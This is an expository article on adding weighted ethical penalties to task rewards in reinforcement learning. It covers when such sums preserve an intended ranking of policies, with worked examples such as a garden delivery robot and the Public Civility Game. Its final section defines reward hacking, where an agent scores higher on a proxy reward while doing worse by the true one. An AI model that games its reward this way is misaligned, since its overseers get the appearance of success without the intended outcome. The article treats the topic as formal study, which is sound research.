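# Weighted ethical penalties in reinforcement learning: when adding an ethical term to a task reward preserves the intended ordering of policies

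## Task rewards and weighted ethical penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that designers assign to events, such as points for finishing a job or a small penalty for each step it takes. If the reward covers only the job, nothing in training discourages the agent from doing harm along the way. Designers often address this by writing a second reward for conduct, which is negative when the agent breaks a moral or social rule and sometimes positive when it does something praiseworthy. They multiply this ethical term by a number, called the weight, add the result to the task reward, and train the agent on the sum. The method works only if the sum ranks the agent's possible behaviours in the order the designers intended.

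### States, policies and value

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

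Suppose a delivery robot stands at a garden gate with a parcel. It can roll straight across a flower bed to the door, or it can follow the path, which turns a corner and takes one more step. The states are the gate, the corner and the door, and the robot has a choice only at the gate. It earns 10 points when it reaches the door, where the episode ends.

A policy is a rule that determines how the agent chooses its action in each state. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in a given state. Under a stochastic policy, it picks an action at random with set probabilities, like a robot tossing a coin at the gate.

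To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards that each one brings in, usually with a discount on later rewards. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward that arrives t steps after the start counts for γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.9, crossing the bed is worth 10 points and taking the path is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Since chance may enter through the policy or the surroundings, the figure that matters is the expected total, the average over all the ways things could go. For the coin-tossing robot it is 9.5. This expected total of task reward is the task value of the policy, V0:

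V0 = E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ]

where r(t) is the task reward at step t and E stands for the expected value.

A problem with finitely many states and actions and a single reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes turns on the best value attainable from each state, v(s), which satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = the maximum, over actions, of E[ reward + γ·v(next state) ]

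An agent that randomises in state s obtains an average of the values of the actions it mixes. This average cannot exceed the highest of those values, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action. Grand-Clément shows that even a policy that remembers the entire past can do no better. When two actions tie for best, a stochastic policy that mixes them in any proportion is also optimal.

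The theorem also narrows the search to a finite set of policies. A robot with four possible moves on a grid of 100 squares has 4^100 deterministic policies, roughly 10^60. That is too many to check one by one, but the proof that a large enough ethical weight exists relies on the number being finite.

### One score from several rewards

Now suppose that a robot crossing the flower bed crushes a plant half the time, and that the designers record −1 for each crushed plant. Every step then yields a task reward and an ethical term, and every policy has a value for each. The ethical value, Ve, is the expected discounted total of the ethical term. It is −0.5 for crossing the bed and 0 for taking the path.

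With two numbers per policy, "best" loses its plain meaning. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that vectors of values give only a partial ordering: crossing the bed is better for the task, taking the path is better for the plants, and nothing in the model settles the matter. Something has to turn the pair into a single number. Researchers call a function that does this a scalarisation function, and the simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum. For a task and an ethical term it gives the scalarised objective

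V0 + w·Ve

with w a positive number.

| Policy at the gate | V0 | Ve | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bed | 10 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Take the path | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Toss a coin | 9.5 | −0.25 | 9.25 | 8.75 |

The robot learns to go through the flowers when the ethical term has a weight of 1, and around them when the weight is 3, even though the task, the garden and the ethical term itself are the same.

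The same method works for any number of components. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, imagine a passenger in a self-driving car who gives speed a weight of 0.1, cost saving 0.5 and comfort 0.4. As the car approaches a speed bump, braking yields the rewards (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1), which combine to −0.04 + 0.2 + 0.84 = 1. Accelerating yields (5, −0.2, −1), which combine to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, so with this passenger's weights the car should brake.

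The weights can be read as rates that convert each objective into a common unit. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mine produces several minerals, the weight on each mineral is its price per kilo, and the weighted sum is the money that the whole output would fetch. Similarly, w = 3 subtracts three task points from the delivery robot's score for each plant it crushes. Only the ratio between the weights affects how policies rank, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Roijers and colleagues make the weights sum to 1, while work on ethical rewards more often fixes the task weight at 1. For example, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 rank policies exactly as weights of 1 and 3 do.

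Linear sums owe much of their popularity to a piece of algebra. Write e(t) for the ethical reward at step t. Since expectations add,

V0 + w·Ve = E[ Σ γ^t·r(t) ] + w·E[ Σ γ^t·e(t) ] = E[ Σ γ^t·( r(t) + w·e(t) ) ]

The right-hand side is the value of an ordinary problem with one reward, r + w·e, paid at every step, so the theorem about deterministic policies still applies. Designers can combine the two rewards before training and use any standard learning algorithm, such as REINFORCE or DQN, which Deschamps and colleagues name. A non-linear score may lose these advantages because, as Roijers and colleagues explain, its total may no longer be a sum of step-by-step rewards, which the standard algorithms require. The advantages of a weighted sum are computational, and they don't answer the objection that it cannot express some moral priorities at all.

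### Choosing the term and choosing its weight

The designers of the delivery robot decided to count crushed plants and to subtract a certain amount from the reward for each. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar treat these two decisions as separate tasks. The first, reward specification, turns ethical knowledge into rewards. The second, ethical embedding, builds those rewards into the environment where the agent learns.

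Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues divide their ethical term into a normative reward, which is never positive and penalises violations of requirements, and an evaluative reward, which is never negative and is given for praiseworthy acts. They keep the two separate so that an agent cannot accumulate praiseworthy acts while neglecting its obligations. In the final sum, however, both have the same weight, so they merge into a single term. Merging them is safe because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require that some policy maximises both rewards at once, and any policy that maximises the merged total must then maximise each one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) starts with a single ethical reward and gives the task and ethical rewards weights (1, w), which is the form V0 + w·Ve.

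A mistake in the ethical term needs a different fix from a mistake in its weight. If the term penalizes the robot for crushing a plant only when the owner is at the window, raising the weight makes the robot more careful while the owner is there but doesn't protect the plants at other times. If the term is right but a weight of 1 is too low to keep the robot from crossing the garden bed, raising the weight helps.

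In practice the two decisions are often hard to separate, because training depends only on the product of weight and penalty. A penalty of 10 with a weight of 1 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 with a weight of 10. Anyone who writes a penalty into a reward function has therefore chosen a weight, even if no w appears in the code.

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) work in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. They define three kinds of violation: killing harmless creatures, harvesting more than eight units of wood in an episode, and killing a hostile creature from more than five tiles away. Each violation carries a fixed penalty of 10 points. In one set of runs, they also multiply the penalty by weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 while the game reward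 has a weight of 1, so the effective penalty ranges from 1 to 100 points. Testing a range of weights is more careful than usual. Singh and colleagues remark that most multi-objective systems use a fixed linear score with weights chosen by hand.

A second example comes from self-driving cars. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, train a model to choose between staying on course and swerving when a collision is imminent. Their reward is a weighted sum, by default 0.3 times a basic safety reward plus 0.7 times a reward learned from human preferences. An optional third term subtracts 100 whenever the car swerves into a pedestrian. They say they chose 100 because it is large relative to any positive reward the car could earn, so the policy would never select such a swerve. This reasoning is sound for their benchmark, where each scenario consists of a single decision.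 It may not hold over many steps, because one violation can lead to a long run of task rewards whose total exceeds the penalty, even if the penalty is larger than any one of them.

### From ethics shaping to common practice

Wu and Lin (2018) introduced an early and much-cited version of the idea, called ethics shaping, in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which first circulated in 2017. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what designers hoped to gain from an added reward. Wu and Lin wanted to save designers from having to list every ethical rule. They assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing, so records of ordinary behaviour could replace the rules.

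From such records they built a "human policy", an estimate of how likely a person would be to take each action in each state. During training they compared it with the agent's current policy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. If the agent was more likely than a person to take an action that people almost never take, it received a penalty of c_n times the divergence. If it was less likely than a person to take an action that people nearly always take, it received a bonus of c_p times the divergence for taking that action. Otherwise the added reward was zero. The constants c_n and c_p served as the weight.

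Wu and Lin tested shaping in three simulations with SARSA, a standard learning algorithm. In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk, earning 20 points for reaching the milk and losing 1 for each move that doesn't reach it. The room holds 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, but the task reward ignores both. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot has many ways to take the babies into account without taking longer. With shaping, it hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than it did without shaping. It also comforted more crying babies than the simulated humans did, and it learned the route about as quickly as before.

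The other two simulations put the agent in traffic, where it lost 20 points of task reward for a collision and gained half a point for driving straight. In Driving and Avoiding, injured cats lay in some of the lanes, and shaping greatly reduced the number that the car hit, with no significant change in collisions or total task reward. In Driving and Rescuing, the car instead had to drive to elderly people with dementia who were stranded in the traffic. The shaped agent rescued many more of them but earned a slightly lower task reward.

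These results are weaker evidence than they may look, because Wu and Lin had no recordings of real people and generated the human data from random walks and hand-written rules, such as a 0.95 probability of comforting a crying baby next to the walker. The experiments show that shaping can teach an agent a known rule, but leave open whether everyday behaviour contains the rules one would want. Wu and Lin also reported the best results over different settings of c_n and c_p, without a theory of how large these constants should be. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues later cited the work as an example of linear weighting with no guarantee that the agent learns to behave ethically. The formula V0 + w·Ve also assumes a fixed ethical term, whereas the shaping reward depends on the agent's current policy and so changes as the agent learns.

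Ethical rewards have since become common, at least within machine ethics, a small field that studies how to make automated systems behave ethically. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work published before 4 January 2024. They found 605 results and kept either 62 or 48 (the review gives both figures). They list 22 papers that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy, the next most commonly modified component of the learning system. They class 13 papers as multi-objective reinforcement learning. The number of papers published each year rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year covered. Not all 22 papers use a fixed weighted sum, so the count covers ethical rewards more broadly. Vishwanath and colleagues describe adding an ethical signal alongside the ordinary task rewards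 as one of the main trends in the field.

They also found that researchers rarely share test environments, and that most compare their ethical agent with one that has no ethical component. This comparison can show that a penalty changes behaviour, but not that the weight was right. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, observes that although most approaches to multi-objective problems collapse the objectives into one score, the theoretical foundations remain incomplete. The delivery robot's designers wanted it to take the path, but with a weight of 1 the flower bed scored highest. They could check that case by hand, but designers facing 10^60 policies need another way to tell whether V0 + w·Ve ranks them as intended.

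## What it means to preserve an ordering of policies

An intended ordering ranks every policy, including policies that nobody wants the agent to adopt. The designers of the delivery robot want it to spare the plants first and save time second, so they rank a robot that crosses the flower bed one time in ten above one that decides by coin toss, and the coin-tosser above one that always crosses. The score V0 + w·Ve may reproduce the whole ranking, match it only on which policies are best, or only put nearly best policies first. A weight w that achieves one of these may fail to achieve another.

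### Three strengths of agreement

Full agreement is the strictest requirement. For every pair of policies π and π′,

the designers rank π at least as high as π′ ⇔ score(π) ≥ score(π′)

Ties count as well: if the designers are indifferent between two policies, the two must have equal scores.

Agreement on the best policies is a weaker requirement. The policies with the highest score must be exactly those at the top of the intended ordering, but the rest may come in any order. A score that gives every policy zero fails this requirement because it makes every policy optimal, not just the intended best one.

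Near agreement requires every policy with the highest score to have values within a tolerance ε of those of an intended best policy. The designers choose ε and how to measure the distance between the values of two policies.

In the 2026 paper, Rodriguez-Soto calls scores that meet these requirements representative, quasi-representative and near-representative. Full agreement implies agreement on the best policies wherever a best policy exists. Agreement on the best policies implies near agreement at any positive tolerance, as long as all the best policies have the same values.

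Policies that tie under a lexicographic order do have the same values. Such an order ranks policies by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then second. The robot's designers intend this kind of order, with ethical value ahead of task value. The top policies are those with the highest task value among the policies that achieve the best possible ethical value. Proofs that a large enough ethical weight exists concern these top policies. They aim to show that the weighted reward and the intended order agree on the best policies, and they leave open whether the two agree on the rest of the ranking.

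Whether it is enough to preserve only the optimal policy depends on how well training works. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that making one chosen deterministic policy optimal is nearly trivial, because a reward of 0 for the chosen action in each state and −1 for any other action does it. They prefer to ask for the whole ordering, because in a complex setting such as robotics training seldom finds the optimum, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for comparing 17 ways of specifying an objective by the orderings each can express.

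This is a good reason to doubt that agreement on the best policies is enough in practice. It is a weaker reason to require full agreement, because a learning algorithm compares only the policies it comes across, and a wrong order between two policies it would never settle on does no harm.

### Three actions and their mixtures

An example from Rodriguez-Soto shows how much the standards can differ. An agent chooses one of three actions, and the episode ends. Action A yields the values (1, 0), B yields (0, 1) and C yields (1, 1), and the first value has priority. Rodriguez-Soto leaves the values abstract, but they fit the ethical case if the first, x, is the ethical value and the second, y, is the task value. The intended ordering, from best to worst, is then C, A, B.

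The score 0.9x + 0.1y is 1 for C, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, which is the intended order. It ranks policies exactly as V0 + 9·Ve does. The table compares this score with two others and also includes a policy that picks C 95% of the time and B 5% of the time.

| | Always C (1, 1) | Always A (1, 0) | 95% C, 5% B (0.95, 1) | Always B (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9x + 0.1y | 1 | 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.1 |
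| 0.1x + 0.9y | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| x alone | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

Agreement on the best policies is easy to get here. A policy that picks A with probability a and B with probability b has the values (1 − b, 1 − a). If x has weight α and y has weight 1 − α, its score is

1 − α·b − (1 − α)·a

For any α strictly between 0 and 1, this is highest only when a and b are both zero, so always choosing C is the single best policy. That holds even for 0.1x + 0.9y, which reverses the designers' priorities, because C is best on both values and the weights don't change which policy is best. The weights do matter if the agent never tries C during training. Under 0.1x + 0.9y, an agent that has tried only A and B settles on B, the worst policy in the intended ordering.

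For full agreement, the score must also order all the random mixtures correctly. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) used the three actions to argue that no linear score can do this, and the 2026 paper repeats the argument. Both versions compare mixtures of A and B. In the later one, the score must rank (1, 0) above (0.999, 0.001), and Rodriguez-Soto concludes that α would have to exceed 0.9.

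That step is mistaken. The scores of the two policies differ by 0.001·(2α − 1), which is positive for any α above 0.5. With α = 0.9, the scores are 0.9 and 0.8992, already in the right order. Every other pair of mixtures of A and B is also ordered correctly, because each gain in y along that line comes with an equal loss in x. The score 10x + y from the 2024 paper also passes every comparison that the paper sets for mixtures.

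The conclusion is nevertheless correct, and a different comparison proves it. Take a policy that picks C with probability 1 − δ and B with probability δ, where δ is a small positive number. Its values are (1 − δ, 1). The intended ordering places A above it, since A's ethical value is 1 and the mixture's is slightly less. The score agrees only if

α > α·(1 − δ) + (1 − α), which means α > 1/(1 + δ)

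For δ = 0.1 the weight α on x must exceed about 0.909, for δ = 0.01 about 0.990, and for δ = 0.001 about 0.999. No α below 1 is large enough for every δ. Setting α = 1 also fails, because the score then doesn't depend on y and A ties with C.

In the form V0 + w·Ve, the condition is w > 1/δ. For any weight, some mixtures are too close to A for the score to rank them correctly. But because task values in this example differ by at most 1, the score can misorder two policies only if their ethical values differ by 1/w or less. Raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 lowers that limit from 0.1 to 0.001.

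The example depends on mixtures and on policies such as A and C, which share an ethical value but differ in task value. If only deterministic policies are allowed, a finite problem has finitely many pairs to order, so some weight is large enough to order them all correctly. In the garden gate problem, policies with the same ethical value also have the same task value. A robot that crosses the bed with probability p has V0 = 9 + p and Ve = −0.5p, so its score is 9 + p·(1 − w/2). With any weight above 2, the score falls as p rises, which gives the full lexicographic order, mixtures included. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards depending only on the current state and action cannot in general reproduce a lexicographic order, but they allow for cases like this one, in which the two rewards order policies in exactly opposite ways.

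### Scores that are not weighted sums

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that no real-valued function, linear or curved, represents the lexicographic order on the plane. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) gives a general form of the argument. For the ordinary lexicographic order, the argument is as follows.

Suppose some function u represented the order. For any real number r, the point (r, 1) ranks above (r, 0), so u(r, 1) is larger than u(r, 0), and the two values are the ends of an interval on the number line. For any larger number q, the point (q, 0) ranks above (r, 1), so the interval for q lies entirely above the interval for r. The intervals for different real numbers therefore never overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so we could match each real number with a different fraction. But fractions are countable,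 meaning they can be listed one after another, and the real numbers are not, so there are too few fractions to do this. Therefore u cannot exist.

Banerjee extends the result to orderings that compare functions of the values instead of the values themselves. In one example, a car buyer first compares cars on an overall mix of safety and mileage, then breaks ties on mileage alone.

Debreu's argument also covers the three-action example. The mixtures of A, B and C fill the triangle with those points as corners. For every r between 0 and 1, the triangle contains both (r, 1 − r) and (r, 1), which share an ethical value but differ in task value, so the intervals arise as before. Rodriguez-Soto cites Skalse and Abate for the impossibility over arbitrary functions, but their theorem covers only scores that come from a reward. Debreu's result rules out all other scores.

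The proof depends on arbitrarily small differences in ethical value, which designers may not care about. If they round ethical values to three decimal places and treat values that round to the same number as ties, then 1,001 times the rounded ethical value plus the task value ranks every mixture in the example as they intend. However, rounding an expected total is not a linear operation, so the score can no longer be split into rewards that an agent receives step by step.

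### When the best policy is only close

Now suppose the agent has two actions, with values (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.2), and ethical value again comes first. The intended best policy always takes the action worth (1, 0). With w = 10, that policy scores 10, while always taking the other action scores 9.9 + 0.2 = 10.1, so the agent learns the wrong policy. The straight-line distance between the two pairs of values is about 0.2, so the score fails to agree on the best policy but achieves near agreement at a tolerance of 0.25.

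Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on the measure of distance. The straight-line measure treats the two values alike and ignores the direction of a difference. A policy worth (0.8, 0) is also 0.2 away from (1, 0), though it gives up twenty times as much ethical value and gains nothing for the task. The definition in Rodriguez-Soto allows any norm (a mathematical measure of length), so designers can choose one that gives more weight to ethical differences. If they don't, a small ε puts only a loose limit on the ethical loss.

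The looser standard exists for practical reasons. Rodriguez-Soto points out that even standard algorithms for a single reward stop at a policy that is optimal up to a small threshold. A policy learned in a large environment will rarely be exact. The paper's example of near agreement is a 2025 method by Macau and colleagues, which uses deep reinforcement learning to approximate a lexicographic order with a linear score where exact methods are infeasible.

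### A score that exists but cannot train an agent

A score can agree with the intended ordering on the best policies for a very wide range of orderings, including lexicographic ones. In the 2026 paper, Rodriguez-Soto proves that a finite problem has a score of this kind whenever the intended ordering meets three conditions: the designers can compare any two policies; their comparisons are transitive (if they rank π above π′ and π′ above π″, they also rank π above π″); and for every state under consideration, some policy is best from that state onwards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved an earlier version in 2024.

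Some reasonable-sounding orderings violate the last condition. Suppose an agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the designers want the second value as high as possible provided the agent doesn't neglect the first entirely. Rodriguez-Soto models this with the score x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. An agent that picks (1, 0) with a positive probability p scores 2 − p/2, so a smaller p is always better. At p = 0 the bonus disappears and the score drops to 1. Every policy is therefore worse than some other policy, so there is no best policy for a score to match. A lexicographic order always has a best policy in a finite problem.

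To prove the theorem, Rodriguez-Soto constructs the score by listing the best values attainable from each state, from least to most preferred, and assigning them the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on. All other values score 0. The best values at a state then have the highest score of any values attainable there. Another state's best values may also be attainable there, but they cannot score higher because they cannot rank higher in the designers' ordering.

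In the three-action example, considering only the state where the agent chooses, (1, 1) scores 1 and every other pair of values scores 0. An agent that picks C 999 times in 1,000 therefore gets the same score as one that always picks B, and a learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps would be unable to tell which changes help. Designers must also know the best attainable values to write the score down, so they have to solve the problem before training starts. Rodriguez-Soto recommends scores that agree on the best policies because they make it easy to compare policies numerically and so help agents learn. The score 10x + y does this in the example, but the score in the proof does not. Even Skalse and Abate's simple reward, 0 for C and −1 for anything else, gives −0.001 to the agent that almost always picks C and −1 to the one that always picks B.

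The theorem also leaves open whether a weighted sum can preserve the ordering. This matters because a weighted sum has a property that other scores may lack. Rodriguez-Soto proves that a policy that maximises a weighted sum from the start also maximises it from every state the policy goes on to visit.

With other scores, the best choice can change partway through. In one of the paper's examples, an agent first collects (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). The score is x² + y², where x and y are the totals of the two components. From the start, the totals (1, 6) and (5, 4) score 37 and 41, so the agent should choose (4, 4). Once it reaches the second state, the remaining totals score 36 and 32, so it should choose (0, 6), and no single policy is best from both states.

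### Scoring each episode before averaging

The scores discussed so far are computed from expected totals, which are averages over episodes. One can instead score each episode's totals and then average the scores. Rodriguez-Soto recommends the first method for a commuter who cares about average travel time over months, and the second for a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. The two methods give the same number for a weighted sum, because expectation is linear, but they can differ for other scores.

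Rodriguez-Soto states the existence theorem for both methods, but it is false for per-episode scoring. As a counterexample, suppose an agent must give an indivisible gift to one of two people. Giving it to the first yields (1, 0), and giving it to the second yields (0, 1). The designers rank policies by how close the first person's chance of getting the gift is to one half. They can compare any two policies, their comparisons are transitive, and a fair coin toss is the one best policy, so all three conditions of the theorem hold.

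Now let u be any score for single episodes. If the first person receives the gift with probability p, the expected score is

p·u(1, 0) + (1 − p)·u(0, 1)

This is a straight line in p. If the two outcomes have different scores, the maximum is at one end, where the agent always favours the same person. If they have equal scores, the line is flat and every policy is optimal. The even toss is therefore never the only best policy. Near agreement also fails at any tolerance below about 0.7, because a policy that always favours the same person always attains the highest score, and its values are about 0.7 away from (0.5, 0.5).

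The error is in the step of the proof that assigns expected scores freely, as though the coin toss could have an expected score of 1 while both sure outcomes have 0. Under per-episode scoring, the expected score of the toss is the average of the two sure outcomes' scores. The theorem needs a further condition, at least that whenever a random choice among policies is one of the best, every policy in the mixture is one of the best too. Skalse and Abate make the related point that no ordinary reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the unique optimal policy.

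The theorem still holds in this example when the score applies to expected totals, because min(x, y), the smaller of the two expected values, is highest only at the even toss. But min(x, y) is not a weighted sum. The weighted sum V0 + w·Ve has the same limitation as per-episode scoring. At the garden gate, it gives the coin toss the average of the two routes' scores, so no weight makes the coin toss the robot's only best choice.

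## The weight at which two policies change places

At the garden gate, a robot that takes the path instead of crossing the flower bed gives up 1 point of task value and gains 0.5 of ethical value. It pays 2 task points per unit of ethical value, and with a weight of 2 both routes score 9. Any two policies that trade one value for the other have a weight at which they tie. Call the policy with more task value a and the policy with more ethical value b. Policy b outranks a when

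V0(b) + w·Ve(b) > V0(a) + w·Ve(a)

Collecting the task values on one side and dividing by the positive number Ve(b) − Ve(a) turns this into

w > (V0(a) − V0(b)) / (Ve(b) − Ve(a))

The right-hand side is the exchange ratio of the pair. Policy a ranks higher below that weight, and policy b ranks higher above it. A pair has no exchange ratio if one policy is at least as good on both values and better on one, because that policy then ranks higher at every positive weight.

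The ratio depends on the units of the ethical term. Recording −10 instead of −1 for each crushed plant would lower the ratio at the gate from 2 to 0.2.

### Three policies and four rankings

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a small example, the Public Civility Game. Two agents, L and R, cross a grid towards their own goals, and a piece of garbage lies directly in front of L. R follows a fixed routine, so only L learns. L earns 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each move that does not reach it. The normative reward is −10 if L throws the garbage at R, and the evaluative reward is +10 if L pushes it into the bin.

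Each of three policies is optimal for some weight. Under the Unethical policy, L throws the garbage at R and hurries on. Under the Regimented policy, L doesn't throw the garbage at R but doesn't put it in the bin either. Under the Ethical policy, L puts the garbage in the bin on its way to the goal.

| Policy | Task value | Norm | Praise | Ve (norm + praise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
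| Regimented | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

These figures fit a discount factor of 0.7, which *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar) uses for a slightly different version of the game. With that factor, the Unethical policy reaches the goal on the fourth move, since −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. The Regimented policy arrives on the fifth move and the Ethical policy on the sixth. The praise is worth 2.4 because the garbage lands in the bin on the fifth move, when the 10 points are discounted to 0.7^4 × 10.

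The three pairs have these exchange ratios:

- Unethical and Regimented: (4.67 − 2.27) / 10 = 0.24
- Unethical and Ethical: (4.67 − 0.59) / 12.4 ≈ 0.33
- Regimented and Ethical: (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.70

A rising weight therefore passes through four rankings. The table shows the scores at one weight from each range.

| Weight | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
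| 0.1 | 3.67 | 2.27 | 0.83 | Unethical, Regimented, Ethical |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 2.27 | 1.31 | Regimented, Unethical, Ethical |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 2.27 | 1.79 | Regimented, Ethical, Unethical |
| 1 | −5.33 | 2.27 | 2.99 | Ethical, Regimented, Unethical |

The Unethical and Ethical policies swap places at a weight of 0.33, but the Regimented policy ranks above both there, so the winner stays the same and there are only three winners in all. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the Ethical policy to win, so they list only the two weights at which the winner changes, 0.24 and 0.70. They then set the weight to 0.71, and an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to take the garbage to the bin.

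For these three policies, any weight above 0.70 also happens to give the full intended order, but this fails when a fourth policy is added. Suppose L wanders forever without touching the garbage or reaching its goal. It loses a point on every move, so its task value is −1/(1 − 0.7) = −3.33, and its ethical value is 0. Designers who put civility first rank wandering above throwing garbage at someone, but the two policies score equally at a weight of (4.67 + 3.33)/10 = 0.80. At a weight of 0.75, the Ethical policy already scores highest, but the Unethical policy still scores above wandering.

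The exchange ratio also depends on the environment. In the other version of the game, there are two bins, and half the time R doesn't advance on its first move. The Unethical policy's expected penalty is then 5 instead of 10, and the Regimented policy has a task value of 1.43 and an ethical value of 1.2. The exchange ratio between the two policies rises from 0.24 to (4.67 − 1.43)/6.2 ≈ 0.52. A weight of 0.4 therefore stops L from throwing the garbage in the first version but not in the second, although the penalty for a hit is 10 points in both.

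### When two weights give the same ranking

Each policy's score is a straight-line function of the weight that equals V0 at weight zero and has slope Ve. The lines of two policies with different values cross at most once, at their exchange ratio. If that ratio lies between two weights, the weights rank the pair in opposite orders. If it equals one of the weights, the pair ties only at that weight. Otherwise, the pair keeps its order. Two weights therefore rank a set of policies alike exactly when no pair's exchange ratio lies between them or equals either one.

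The exact weight matters less when a designer has only a few policies to compare. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and each pair changes places at one weight at most, so the ranking can change at no more than 45 weights. Between those weights, the ranking stays the same. In the Civility Game with the wandering policy added, weights of 0.81 and 81 give the same ranking.

Random mixtures remove this freedom. Suppose L randomly chooses which of the three original policies to follow before its first move. The values of all such mixtures fill a triangle with the three policies at its corners. One mixture picks the Unethical policy 1% of the time, the Ethical policy 10% and the Regimented policy 89%, which gives it a task value of 2.126 and an ethical value of 0.14. Its exchange ratio with the Regimented policy is 0.144/0.14, or about 1.03. If the designers intend a weight of 1, the Regimented policy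 should rank higher, with 2.27 against 2.266. If they use 1.1 by mistake, the mixture ranks higher, with 2.28, even though it sometimes throws garbage at R.

A smaller mistake would reverse a different pair. Let w be the intended weight and w′ the one in use, and take a policy whose values lie inside the triangle. Since the triangle extends in every direction around that point, it contains another policy nearby with slightly more ethical value and less task reward, at an exchange ratio between w and w′. The two weights therefore rank these policies in opposite orders. Whenever the attainable values fill an area, any error in the weight reverses some pair.

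At the garden gate, the values of all mixtures lie on a line, so every pair has the same exchange ratio, 2. Weights of 3 and 300 therefore rank all the mixtures identically.

### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem that covers every way a reward can be wrong, including a wrong weight. Reward hacking means that an agent earns more of an imperfect reward, the proxy, while doing worse by the true one. The paper calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

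The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, states that the agent can all reach, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It concerns policies that choose according to the current state alone. The set of policies under comparison must also contain an open set, which means roughly that it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Under these conditions, two rewards that are not hackable must rank all the policies in the set identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward and leaves out rewards that rank identically.)

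The proof extends the argument about the triangle to more dimensions. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. With these counts as coordinates, policies that have equal value under a given reward lie on a flat surface. If two rewards have different surfaces through the same policy, some nearby policy is better than it under one reward and worse under the other.

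When the intended ordering is itself a weighted sum, this means that a wrong weight either leaves the ranking of all random policies unchanged or reverses at least one pair, and cannot merely turn some preferences into ties. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only the policies within any fixed margin of the optimum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

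A proxy reward can more easily avoid reversing the order of any two policies when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 for each room reverses no pair of deterministic policies, because any two rooms have a higher true reward than any single room. If the true reward for the kitchen were 3, the proxy would wrongly rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen. Even with the original rewards, the proxy can misrank policies that randomise. A robot that always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten has an expected proxy reward of 1.1 and a true value of 1.15, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 2.

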